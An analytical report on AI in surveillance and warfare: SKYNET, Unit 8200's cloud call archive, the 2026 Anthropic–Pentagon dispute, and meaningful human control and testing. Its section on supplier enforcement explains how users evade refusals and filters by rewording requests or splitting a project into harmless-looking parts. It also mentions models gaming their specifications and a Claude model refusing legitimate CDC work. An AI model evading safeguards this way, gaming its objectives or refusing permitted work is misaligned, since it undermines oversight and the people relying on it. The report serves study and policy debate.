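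One of the high scorers was probably Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and the NSA's slide labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and an employee of Al Jazeera. The model used only phone behaviour, and a reporter who travels to interview militants could easily have travel patterns similar to those of someone who carries their messages.

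There is no public evidence that SKYNET was killing thousands of innocent people, as some headlines suggested. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and nobody outside the government knows what the NSA did with the scores. Jim Treinen, vice president of security research at ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely had an advisory role. He expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

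### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's cloud

The NSA analysed records of who called whom and from where. A joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that a decade later Unit 8200 was storing recordings of calls on Microsoft's servers. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store far more. An officer who served under him summarised his approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". Late that year Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

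By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. If all of it were calls, one person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear them. At that scale, software has to select which calls people listen to.

Microsoft said it did not know its products stored civilians' calls, and that its work with the unit was on cybersecurity. The Israeli army said it operates under legally supervised agreements and in line with international law. After publication, the army sent +972 Magazine a second statement denying that Microsoft was storing or processing data with it, or had done so before.

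The Guardian published its findings on 6 August 2025. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit this type of use. On 25 September the company cut off some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), a message to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith, reports that the review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

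The review did not confirm the main allegation. Investigators examined Microsoft's business records but not the ministry's files, because the company promises not to look at customers' content. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that the findings were unchanged when Covington finished. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that this leaves open what the army stored and how it used it.

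Cutting off the service may have had little practical effect. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that unnamed military officials told Israeli outlets the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. According to GeekWire, the Guardian reported that the unit moved the data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

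Unlike a targeting platform, cloud storage and translation are ordinary office products that do not look like military equipment. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy may not see how they use these products. Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

### From an archive to a list of names

Sariel originally intended the archive to help stop attacks. A wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, had convinced him that traditional intelligence could not stop people who might not know a day ahead that they would attack. According to three intelligence sources, officers also used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza and as a basis for arrests in the West Bank.

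This is function creep, the use of a system or its data for a purpose other than the approved one. An officer who had served in the West Bank told the reporters that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". In that account, people rather than software choose the target, then search years of his calls for something incriminating, which they will find for almost anyone if they have recorded enough.

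Function creep can also work in the other direction, when agencies gradually use a score for more serious decisions. Suppose the service in the city example approves its system to help translators choose which calls to hear first. The list of 10,890 names works well for that, since a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes of a translator's time. A year later the police ask for the list to decide whom to stop at checkpoints, and an army unit then asks for the highest scores as possible targets. The software and its error rate haven't changed, but a wrong flag can now get someone killed. Records of the stops may also enter the database and raise the scores of the people stopped.

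Outsiders can't always tell which stage a system has reached, as in the dispute over whether Israel's Lavender was only a database.

### What US agencies can buy

In the United States, an agency may be able to buy location data instead of intercepting it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a customer's location history from a phone company. But phone apps record location too, and companies called data brokers sell it. *Carpenter* did not address records that the government buys.

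A panel of advisers examined such data purchases for the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Her office declassified the panel's report in June 2023. Pompilio (2023) notes in *ODNI Report Reveals 'Significant' Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens* that the agencies collect a "significant amount" of this data. In *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, an analysis from the privacy group EPIC, Baumohl (2023) says the agencies did not know how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it. According to The Record, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that if the agency had gathered some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe".

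AI makes the same data more revealing. A broker's file might list places and times under a random identifier, without names. But few people share both a home and a workplace, so the places where a phone spends its nights and its working days usually identify its owner. Other stops can reveal visits to a clinic, a mosque or a lover's flat. If an analyst needed an hour to work this out for one phone, a million phones would take her about 500 working years. The labour required protected most people, and software removes the need for it.

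The Internet Governance Project, a research group, considers it perfectly legal for the government to acquire such data in bulk and analyse it with AI, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. "Perfectly" may be too strong, because agencies have their own privacy rules and *Carpenter* leaves room for argument. It is also unclear when lawful analysis becomes mass surveillance. Suppose an agency buys the movements of ten million phones, has software search them all for visits to one address, and shows an analyst 40 names. The agency has watched ten million people if surveillance begins with the purchase or the search, but only 40 if it begins when the analyst reads the names. What counts as surveillance also determines what is covered by Anthropic's limit on using its models for mass domestic surveillance, which helped cause its dispute with the Pentagon.

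### The case for automated analysis

Supporters of automated analysis make a strong practical argument that the data exists, people can't read it all, and it may contain evidence of attackers. The advisory panel wrote that the intelligence agencies "cannot willingly blind" themselves to commercial information, according to The Washington Times (2023), though it also warned that unfettered access could give them more power than the country's constitutional traditions allow. A statement from the director's office (ODNI, 2024) cites the panel's finding that foreign governments can buy the same data. An American ban on purchases would not stop those governments from buying it.

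Several of the Israeli sources insisted that Unit 8200's archive had saved lives by preventing attacks. One said it was reassuring to know that the system would pick up a person saying he wanted to become a martyr. The archive may well have saved lives, but the sources gave no figures, and a person can say he wants to become a martyr without planning an attack.

The same unit failed to warn of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Critics whom Berger cites blame an overreliance on technology, including the belief that speech-to-text programs and internet searches could replace fluency in Arabic. The failure counts against the assumption that an agency that collects more will miss less. But one failure doesn't show that the surveillance was useless, since it may have stopped smaller attacks.

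Defenders of these programmes also point to safeguards. The advisory panel wanted agencies to catalogue the commercial data they hold, a modest but necessary request if they don't know what they have bought. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended tools to "mine the miners and track the trackers" and regular reviews of privacy law, according to *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* (Schneier, 2008). A log of every search could expose an analyst who looks up a former girlfriend, but it would do less to prevent searches for an excuse to arrest someone if the analyst's superiors had ordered them.

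The council also called for meaningful redress for people a programme wrongly harms. This is probably the hardest safeguard to provide in secret surveillance, because people can't complain until they learn that a system flagged them, and the phone repairer would know only that the police keep stopping him.

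## Whether suppliers may limit military use of their models

The company that supplies surveillance software can object before anyone uses it, unlike the people the software wrongly flags. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

### How the dispute unfolded

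Much of the correspondence became public when Anthropic sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always excluded the two uses in dispute. The Pentagon did not treat these exclusions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

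That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

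Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.

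The formal letter of 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The law the letter cites defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

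| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the first designation | The designation under the second law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended the measures | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

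Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. In it, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for distrust. Yet on 4 March, after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

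The appeals court gave the defense secretary much more discretion. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the second law requires a finding of malice. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. It also cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

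On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

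There appeared to be no public report of a decision on the petition by early December 2026, so the second designation was still in force. Michael confirmed on CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the government as a whole still deals with Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that the company has made its newest cybersecurity model available to vetted public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud.

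### Anthropic's argument on weapons

Amodei did not argue that machines must never choose whom to kill. In his February statement he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. His case against supplying Claude for them in 2026 has four steps:

1. A fully autonomous weapon takes humans "out of the loop entirely" and selects and engages targets by itself.
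2. The most advanced AI systems are not yet reliable enough to do this, and they cannot be relied on for the judgement that trained soldiers exercise. The guardrails that might compensate do not exist yet.
3. Such a weapon would therefore endanger American troops and civilians.
4. Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that does so.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which can become false. If a future Claude made fewer mistakes than trained soldiers and had proper oversight, the argument would no longer give Anthropic a reason to refuse.

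The evidence mostly supports Amodei on reliability. In Drinkall's crisis simulations, all three language models chose to attack civilian objects, and every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested sometimes gamed its specification. But neither study tested a language model operating a weapon. Amodei's statement also gives neither an error rate for Claude nor a rate he would accept, so a Pentagon official could fairly ask how the department would know that it had met his standard.

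The official could also object that the buyer should judge whether a weapon works, and the Pentagon has its own tests and reviews for autonomous weapons. But these tests do not oblige a manufacturer to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei based the limits on what Anthropic had learned about its own models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company might know of a weakness that a few months of military testing would miss. It might also exaggerate a weakness, so an independent test would be more convincing than either side's assurance.

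The limit is narrower than it sounds. Taken literally, it would allow Claude to run a weapon with a human on the loop, and Directive 3000.09 counts such a weapon as autonomous. It also had little to do with the drones already choosing targets in Ukraine, which usually run small vision models, not large language models.

More importantly, the limit did not cover decision-support systems. Analysts could still use Claude in Project Maven to look for targets, as long as a person approved the strike. Anthropic's terms addressed the last step of gradual delegation, removing human approval, but not the problem of approval that is only nominal.

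### Its argument on surveillance

Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance would apply even if Claude were perfectly reliable. He calls such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argues that some of it is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. His example is the personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant. A more accurate model would extract more from that data, making the problem worse.

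Reliability played a small part in the dispute over surveillance. According to the district court, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But while better engineering could end the dispute over weapons on Anthropic's terms, settling the one over surveillance would probably require a change in the law.

Anthropic's surveillance argument is more open to the objection that a company is imposing its values on an elected government. If Congress has allowed agencies to buy location data, an executive who dislikes that decision has no obvious standing to reverse it. Anthropic could reply that refusing to help does not reverse the decision. A law that lets an agency analyse certain records doesn't require every software company to help, just as a law that permits a war doesn't require every engineer to work on it.

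That reply is convincing when the government can use another supplier. It would be weaker if only three companies could do the work and all three refused, because their executives would then have decided a question that Congress had left open. Anthropic came closest to this position when it was the first company to put an advanced model on classified networks. But by February 2026, Hegseth was telling its representatives that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

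### The government's argument

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it wanted neither of the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the website of WFMD, a radio station. The Pentagon saw the dispute as being about who sets the limits. It maintained that this was up to the law and the president, whom Americans can vote against if they dislike the Pentagon's rules, and "not unelected tech executives", as Hegseth put it.

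A government could sensibly refuse to sign away the right to do something it has no plan to do. The two parties may later disagree about what a contract's limit means, and the Pentagon did not want soldiers to be bound by a supplier's interpretation. Fighting a war under several companies' rules at once would also have been awkward.

But "all lawful purposes" is a weaker limit than it appears, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules itself. One of them, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop. Two months after Parnell's assurance, the Pentagon also approved the targeting doctrine that raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems". Parnell answered the concern about surveillance by saying it is illegal, but he did not address the case that worried Anthropic, the bulk analysis of data that agencies can buy legally.

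The government's practical objection was that the military would need case-by-case permission for uses close to Anthropic's limits. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Suppose an analyst uses Claude at two in the morning to trace a foreign hacking group through 50,000 online accounts, and finds that 3,000 belong to Americans. It isn't obvious whether this counts as mass domestic surveillance. If the analyst has to ask Anthropic, the hackers may be gone before she reaches an executive with clearance to hear the facts.

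This is a good reason not to let a supplier rule on individual operations, but a less convincing reason to reject fixed limits, since the call was for exceptions and a clear definition of "mass" could have settled many cases in advance. Amodei denied wanting a role in operational decisions and wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, its two limits had never slowed the military's use of its models. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

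In his memo, Michael also raised the possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If a supplier could do that, a commander would be right to avoid its software whatever the contract's terms. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and it abandoned that part of its case.

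The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. This is possible in principle, because the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run before approving each new model could miss such a change. But the same is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box". It said Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted the company.

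An incident from an actual operation contributed to this. In a comment to a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in the operation. The record does not show whether the executive was concerned about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

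In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon without accusing Anthropic of sabotage. He thinks Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Commanders do have to plan around such uncertainty, but they could reduce it by keeping a second supplier ready or by not buying from Anthropic at all.

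Anthropic's lawyer made the second suggestion to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's argument is a good one for ending a contract, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's attempt to bar every military contractor from any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller supplier that expected the same treatment would probably accept any terms the Pentagon offered.

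### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI's published limits closely resemble the ones that got Anthropic into trouble. Its contracts with the Pentagon rule out three uses, according to a July 2026 OpenAI summary quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Use | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's summary of its contracts |
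|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Weapons | No "fully autonomous weapons" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" |
| Other decisions | No third limit | No "high-stakes automated decisions" |

As written, OpenAI's limits are wider. If "autonomous weapons systems" has the same meaning as in Directive 3000.09, the limits cover weapons with a human on the loop as well as weapons with a human out of the loop. The third limit might also stop a model from putting someone on a watch list without review. Much depends on how "direct" is interpreted, though, because a model could rank targets for a weapon without steering it or ordering it to fire.

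It is puzzling that the Pentagon kept OpenAI as a supplier and blacklisted Anthropic. One possible explanation is that the full contract is narrower than the summary. It may forbid these uses only where existing law or policy already does, which would make it compatible with "any lawful use". Amodei seems to have suspected something like this. In a leaked internal message, he called the protections OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater", though he later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Lin offers another explanation, compatible with the first, that Anthropic's public criticism provoked the government more than its terms did.

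Hegseth's January memo applies to Google and xAI too, so unless the Pentagon made exceptions, their newer contracts should contain the "any lawful use" clause. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after deciding to leave Project Maven, but it removed that pledge from its published principles in February 2025. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had "never raised" its concerns and would never have a veto. If he was right, OpenAI's three limits either restate rules the Pentagon already follows or are promises that nobody at the Pentagon regards as a restriction.

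Michael has since described Anthropic's terms as much broader, saying on CNBC that they prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The emails in the court record contain only the two limits, and Anthropic had supplied Claude for operational planning. He may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

### What a supplier can enforce

Anthropic could not have enforced its limits on the Pentagon by technical means. The district court called them "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot intervene. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all.

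Suppliers have several ways to restrict what customers do, and most of them weaken once a model moves onto a classified network.

| Method | What it can prevent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Any use the contract names, if the customer complies | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Requests the model recognises as forbidden | A user can reword the request |
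| Filters on prompts and answers | Single requests that match a forbidden pattern | A user can divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests |
| Hosting the model | All further use, once the supplier closes the account | The customer may run its own copy |
| Vetting customers | Access by organisations the supplier rejects | It gives no control over an approved customer |

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they remain wherever the model is deployed. They can block legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed for their work. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work. A military customer would probably demand a similar arrangement, and would often be right to do so for legitimate work.

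They are also unreliable against someone who keeps trying. If a model refuses a forbidden request 95 per cent of the time and each new wording is an independent attempt, a user who tries 50 wordings has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but wording can matter a lot, as shown by the earlier finding that models which refused to discuss nuclear strikes would launch them in an academic game.

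A filter that checks each request separately cannot detect mass surveillance. A program that uses Claude to translate one message, match one address or summarise one person's week is doing nothing unusual, but ten million such requests amount to mass surveillance. To detect it, the supplier would have to count requests and know whom they concern, and an intelligence agency would not willingly share that information.

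A supplier has the most power when it hosts the model itself, because it can stop the service, as Microsoft did with some of the Israeli defence ministry's services. The Pentagon, however, got Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic's role ended when it delivered the model. A military that wants protection from a supplier's change of mind will prefer this arrangement, or a copy on its own hardware, but either one removes the supplier's best means of stopping abuse.

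Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy of Claude from outside, just as Nvidia could not switch off the computer module in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia. But anyone can resell Nvidia's module, so the company may not know who its customer is, and the module will run whatever model the buyer loads. Anthropic knew its customer, negotiated terms, shaped how the model responds, and could decline to supply the next version. Declining matters more as rival models improve and the deployed copy falls behind, but it affects only future use. YOLOv5, the software that usually runs on those Russian drones, is free for anyone to download, so its developers cannot choose who gets it.

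## What keeps a human decision real

Once the Pentagon runs a model on a classified network, the supplier can do little to ensure that a person really decides whom to watch or attack. Whether a person does depends on how the military designs, tests and uses the system. Most proposals for keeping the decision human aim for meaningful human control, a standard that requires people to understand, foresee and be able to direct a system's use of force, and to answer for it.

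An officer who approves targets without reading the files is in the loop but does not meet this standard. A commander who decides in advance where and when a weapon may fire might meet it, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

### Two conditions for control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Roughly, it holds that people control what they do if the process behind the action is their own and would respond to good reasons for acting differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied a similar idea to a whole system, including the machine, the people who use it and the rules they follow.

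Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A lift door that reopens when someone puts an arm in the way tracks its designers' reasons, even though nobody is watching it. When the sensor misses a thin walking stick, the door fails to track those reasons.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for the results, so putting someone's name on a form is not enough.

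### A drone in a field and a ranked list

Suppose a commander who wants to stop an armoured advance sends a drone to search a square of open farmland, two kilometres on each side, for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. She would not want it to hit a tank whose crew was surrendering, or one that her own side had captured, but the drone would attack those too because its software responds only to the shape of a tank. Its attacks fit her reasons only if no such tanks are there, which depends on the place as much as on the software. The fit would be far worse if she sent the same drone to hunt pickup trucks in a town.

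Whether the attack traces back to her depends on what she knows. She meets the condition if she has seen the test results, knows that the drone confuses combine harvesters with tanks, and has checked that nobody is harvesting. But if her unit received the drones last week with a one-page manual, she has ordered the attack without understanding the weapon, and the engineers who understand it didn't know which field she would choose.

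Suppose an officer approves a list of 40 buildings ranked by a decision-support system. One way to check the tracking condition is to ask what would have happened if building 12 had recently become a school. An officer who opens a new satellite image might see the playground and refuse. One who only checks that the coordinates match the file would approve the building either way, so her approval doesn't make the system respond any better to the facts. As for tracing, her signature makes her easy to identify, but she may think a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten such buildings are military, which the engineers never showed.

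On this account, a drone that attacks without approval in an empty field can be under better human control than a target list that an officer signs. This is an advantage over the legal definitions, which leave out how much the person knew.

But the account sets no threshold for its two conditions, which both come in degrees. It also depends on which reasons count as the relevant moral ones. Israeli intelligence officers said their army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. A system that followed that policy perfectly would count as a failure under the account only if the policy was wrong, which people have to settle separately.

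### Matching safeguards to failures

The usual safeguards address different failures, so an army can't make up for a lack of one by adding more of another.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | The weapon meets people or objects the commander did not foresee | A civilian object of a permitted type is inside the area |
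| Power to abort | Something changes, or somebody notices a mistake, after launch | Nobody is watching, or jamming cuts the link |
| Evidence shown with each recommendation | The officer lacks the information to judge | The evidence comes from the system that made the mistake |
| Cap on approvals per hour | The officer lacks the time to judge | She doesn't use the time, or her superiors bundle several targets into one approval |
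| Decision logs | Nobody can establish who or what caused a strike | Nobody reads them |
| Testing under realistic conditions | The system works on the range but not in the war | The enemy does something the testers never tried |
| Retesting after changes | A new version behaves differently from the approved one | The system changes without anyone declaring it |

Limits on area and time can matter more than better software. Suppose two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and a drone mistakes one in a hundred of them for a target. In the commander's four square kilometres, it will encounter about four civilian vehicles in half an hour, so she can expect 0.04 mistakes. If she lets it search 100 square kilometres for six hours, it will encounter about 1,200, and she can expect about 12 mistakes, 300 times as many with the same software.

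Evidence helps most when it includes reasons to doubt the target. In the earlier truck example, the commander needed the report that a building firm rented the warehouse, which the model had left out. She would also need the date of each image, and a warning if two reports came from the same source. At Minab, an officer might have looked again if the evidence had included the date somebody last checked the site.

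A cap on how many strikes an officer may approve per hour gives the officer time to check each one without having to ask a hurried superior for it. If a proper check takes seven and a half minutes, the cap should be eight approvals an hour, and an army that wanted to strike faster would have to assign more officers.

A useful log records which version of the software ran, what it displayed, which files the officer opened and how long she spent on them. It could reveal that reviewers reject one target in 1,000 while later investigations find that one in 20 was wrong. It could also protect an officer whose superior overruled her objection.

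### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a weapon

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 includes several of these safeguards, but only for the weapons it covers, and it does not cover most decision-support software. It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander can send a drone to hunt across a whole province for a day and still comply, as long as the drone stays within those limits.

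Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. If a weapon is designed to have a human on the loop, the operator must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be designed that way. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An armed force might claim to meet this requirement by grounding the rest of a batch of drones after one has hit the wrong target.

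The directive's testing requirements are fairly demanding. Weapons must work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", so it isn't enough for a detector to recognise parked trucks on a sunny range. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which they can't list in advance but can look for by varying the conditions widely. After the first operational tests, any further changes must be checked "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Before the weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

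In the first of the two senior reviews, officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use of an autonomous weapon account for "risks to non-targets". An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what was approved. Whoever judges that a retrained model does not differ substantially can therefore prevent a new review.

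The directive also leaves reviewers to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it explains that this does not mean never attacking anything. That is sensible, since the only way to rule out mistakes is not to use the weapon.

These rules do little without testers, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

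### Why agents are hard to test

Testers can show a detector 10,000 labelled pictures and count the mistakes, but an AI agent is much harder to test because it chooses many of its own steps. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

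The table below applies these assumptions to the earlier example, in which a naval officer told an agent to watch a port. The examples are invented.

| What testers assume | How the port agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can bound what the system might do | It chooses its own subgoals |
| They can specify its inputs | It chooses which records to search |
| Its connections stay fixed | It starts passing work to a second agent |
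| It behaves alike on repeated runs | One different early search changes every later step |
| Old results stay current | Its memory has grown since the test |
| Its objective stays the same | After many urgent requests, it favours fast reports over complete ones |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Two agents make sensible plans that need the same patrol boat |
| A person can supervise it | It takes more steps than the officer can follow |

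According to Richard and colleagues, justified confidence requires testers to have a claim about what the system will do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim once the system is in the field. The argument is the weak part when the system is an agent.

Suppose testers run the port agent 500 times and it never misses a ship carrying weapons. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses such a ship in fewer than about 0.6 per cent of runs under those conditions. Three weeks after deployment, the agent has stored a note that fishing boats in the north basin are harmless. Nobody has changed the software, but the testers ran the agent without that note, so the officer can't assume the 0.6 per cent limit still applies.

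Richard and colleagues think testing could still support narrower claims if the methods mature. For example, an ordinary program could block any recommendation that arrives without its source reports, and testers could check that program in the usual way. They could also run one scenario 200 times and report how often the agent's list of suspicious ships changed. Some evidence can come only from actual use, so the decision to field an agent has to be revisited after deployment. An approval might expire after 30 days, or when the agent gets a new tool, and a named officer would have to renew it, which would also help with tracing.

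The paper draws on documents and expert interviews rather than tests of a military agent, and it does not settle how to test whether a person can supervise one. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. Even if the system passed many tests, the Pentagon would not have kept that promise unless someone could explain why the results still applied a month later.

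### The Senate's defence bill

Congress has considered turning some of these safeguards into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft's rules on military AI largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Arms Control Today, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

The draft repeats the directive's word "appropriate" to describe human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". More concretely, it requires that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*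 objects that the text still doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. Neither account indicates that the draft includes a minimum time for review or a right to independent evidence.

The draft bill may still go further than the directive in one respect. According to NOTUS, it would require appropriate human judgement whenever the military uses AI to plan attacks. Such planning is mostly done with decision-support software, which the directive does not cover.

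Its nuclear provision would prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. An officer could therefore decide to launch using a target list that a model had compiled.

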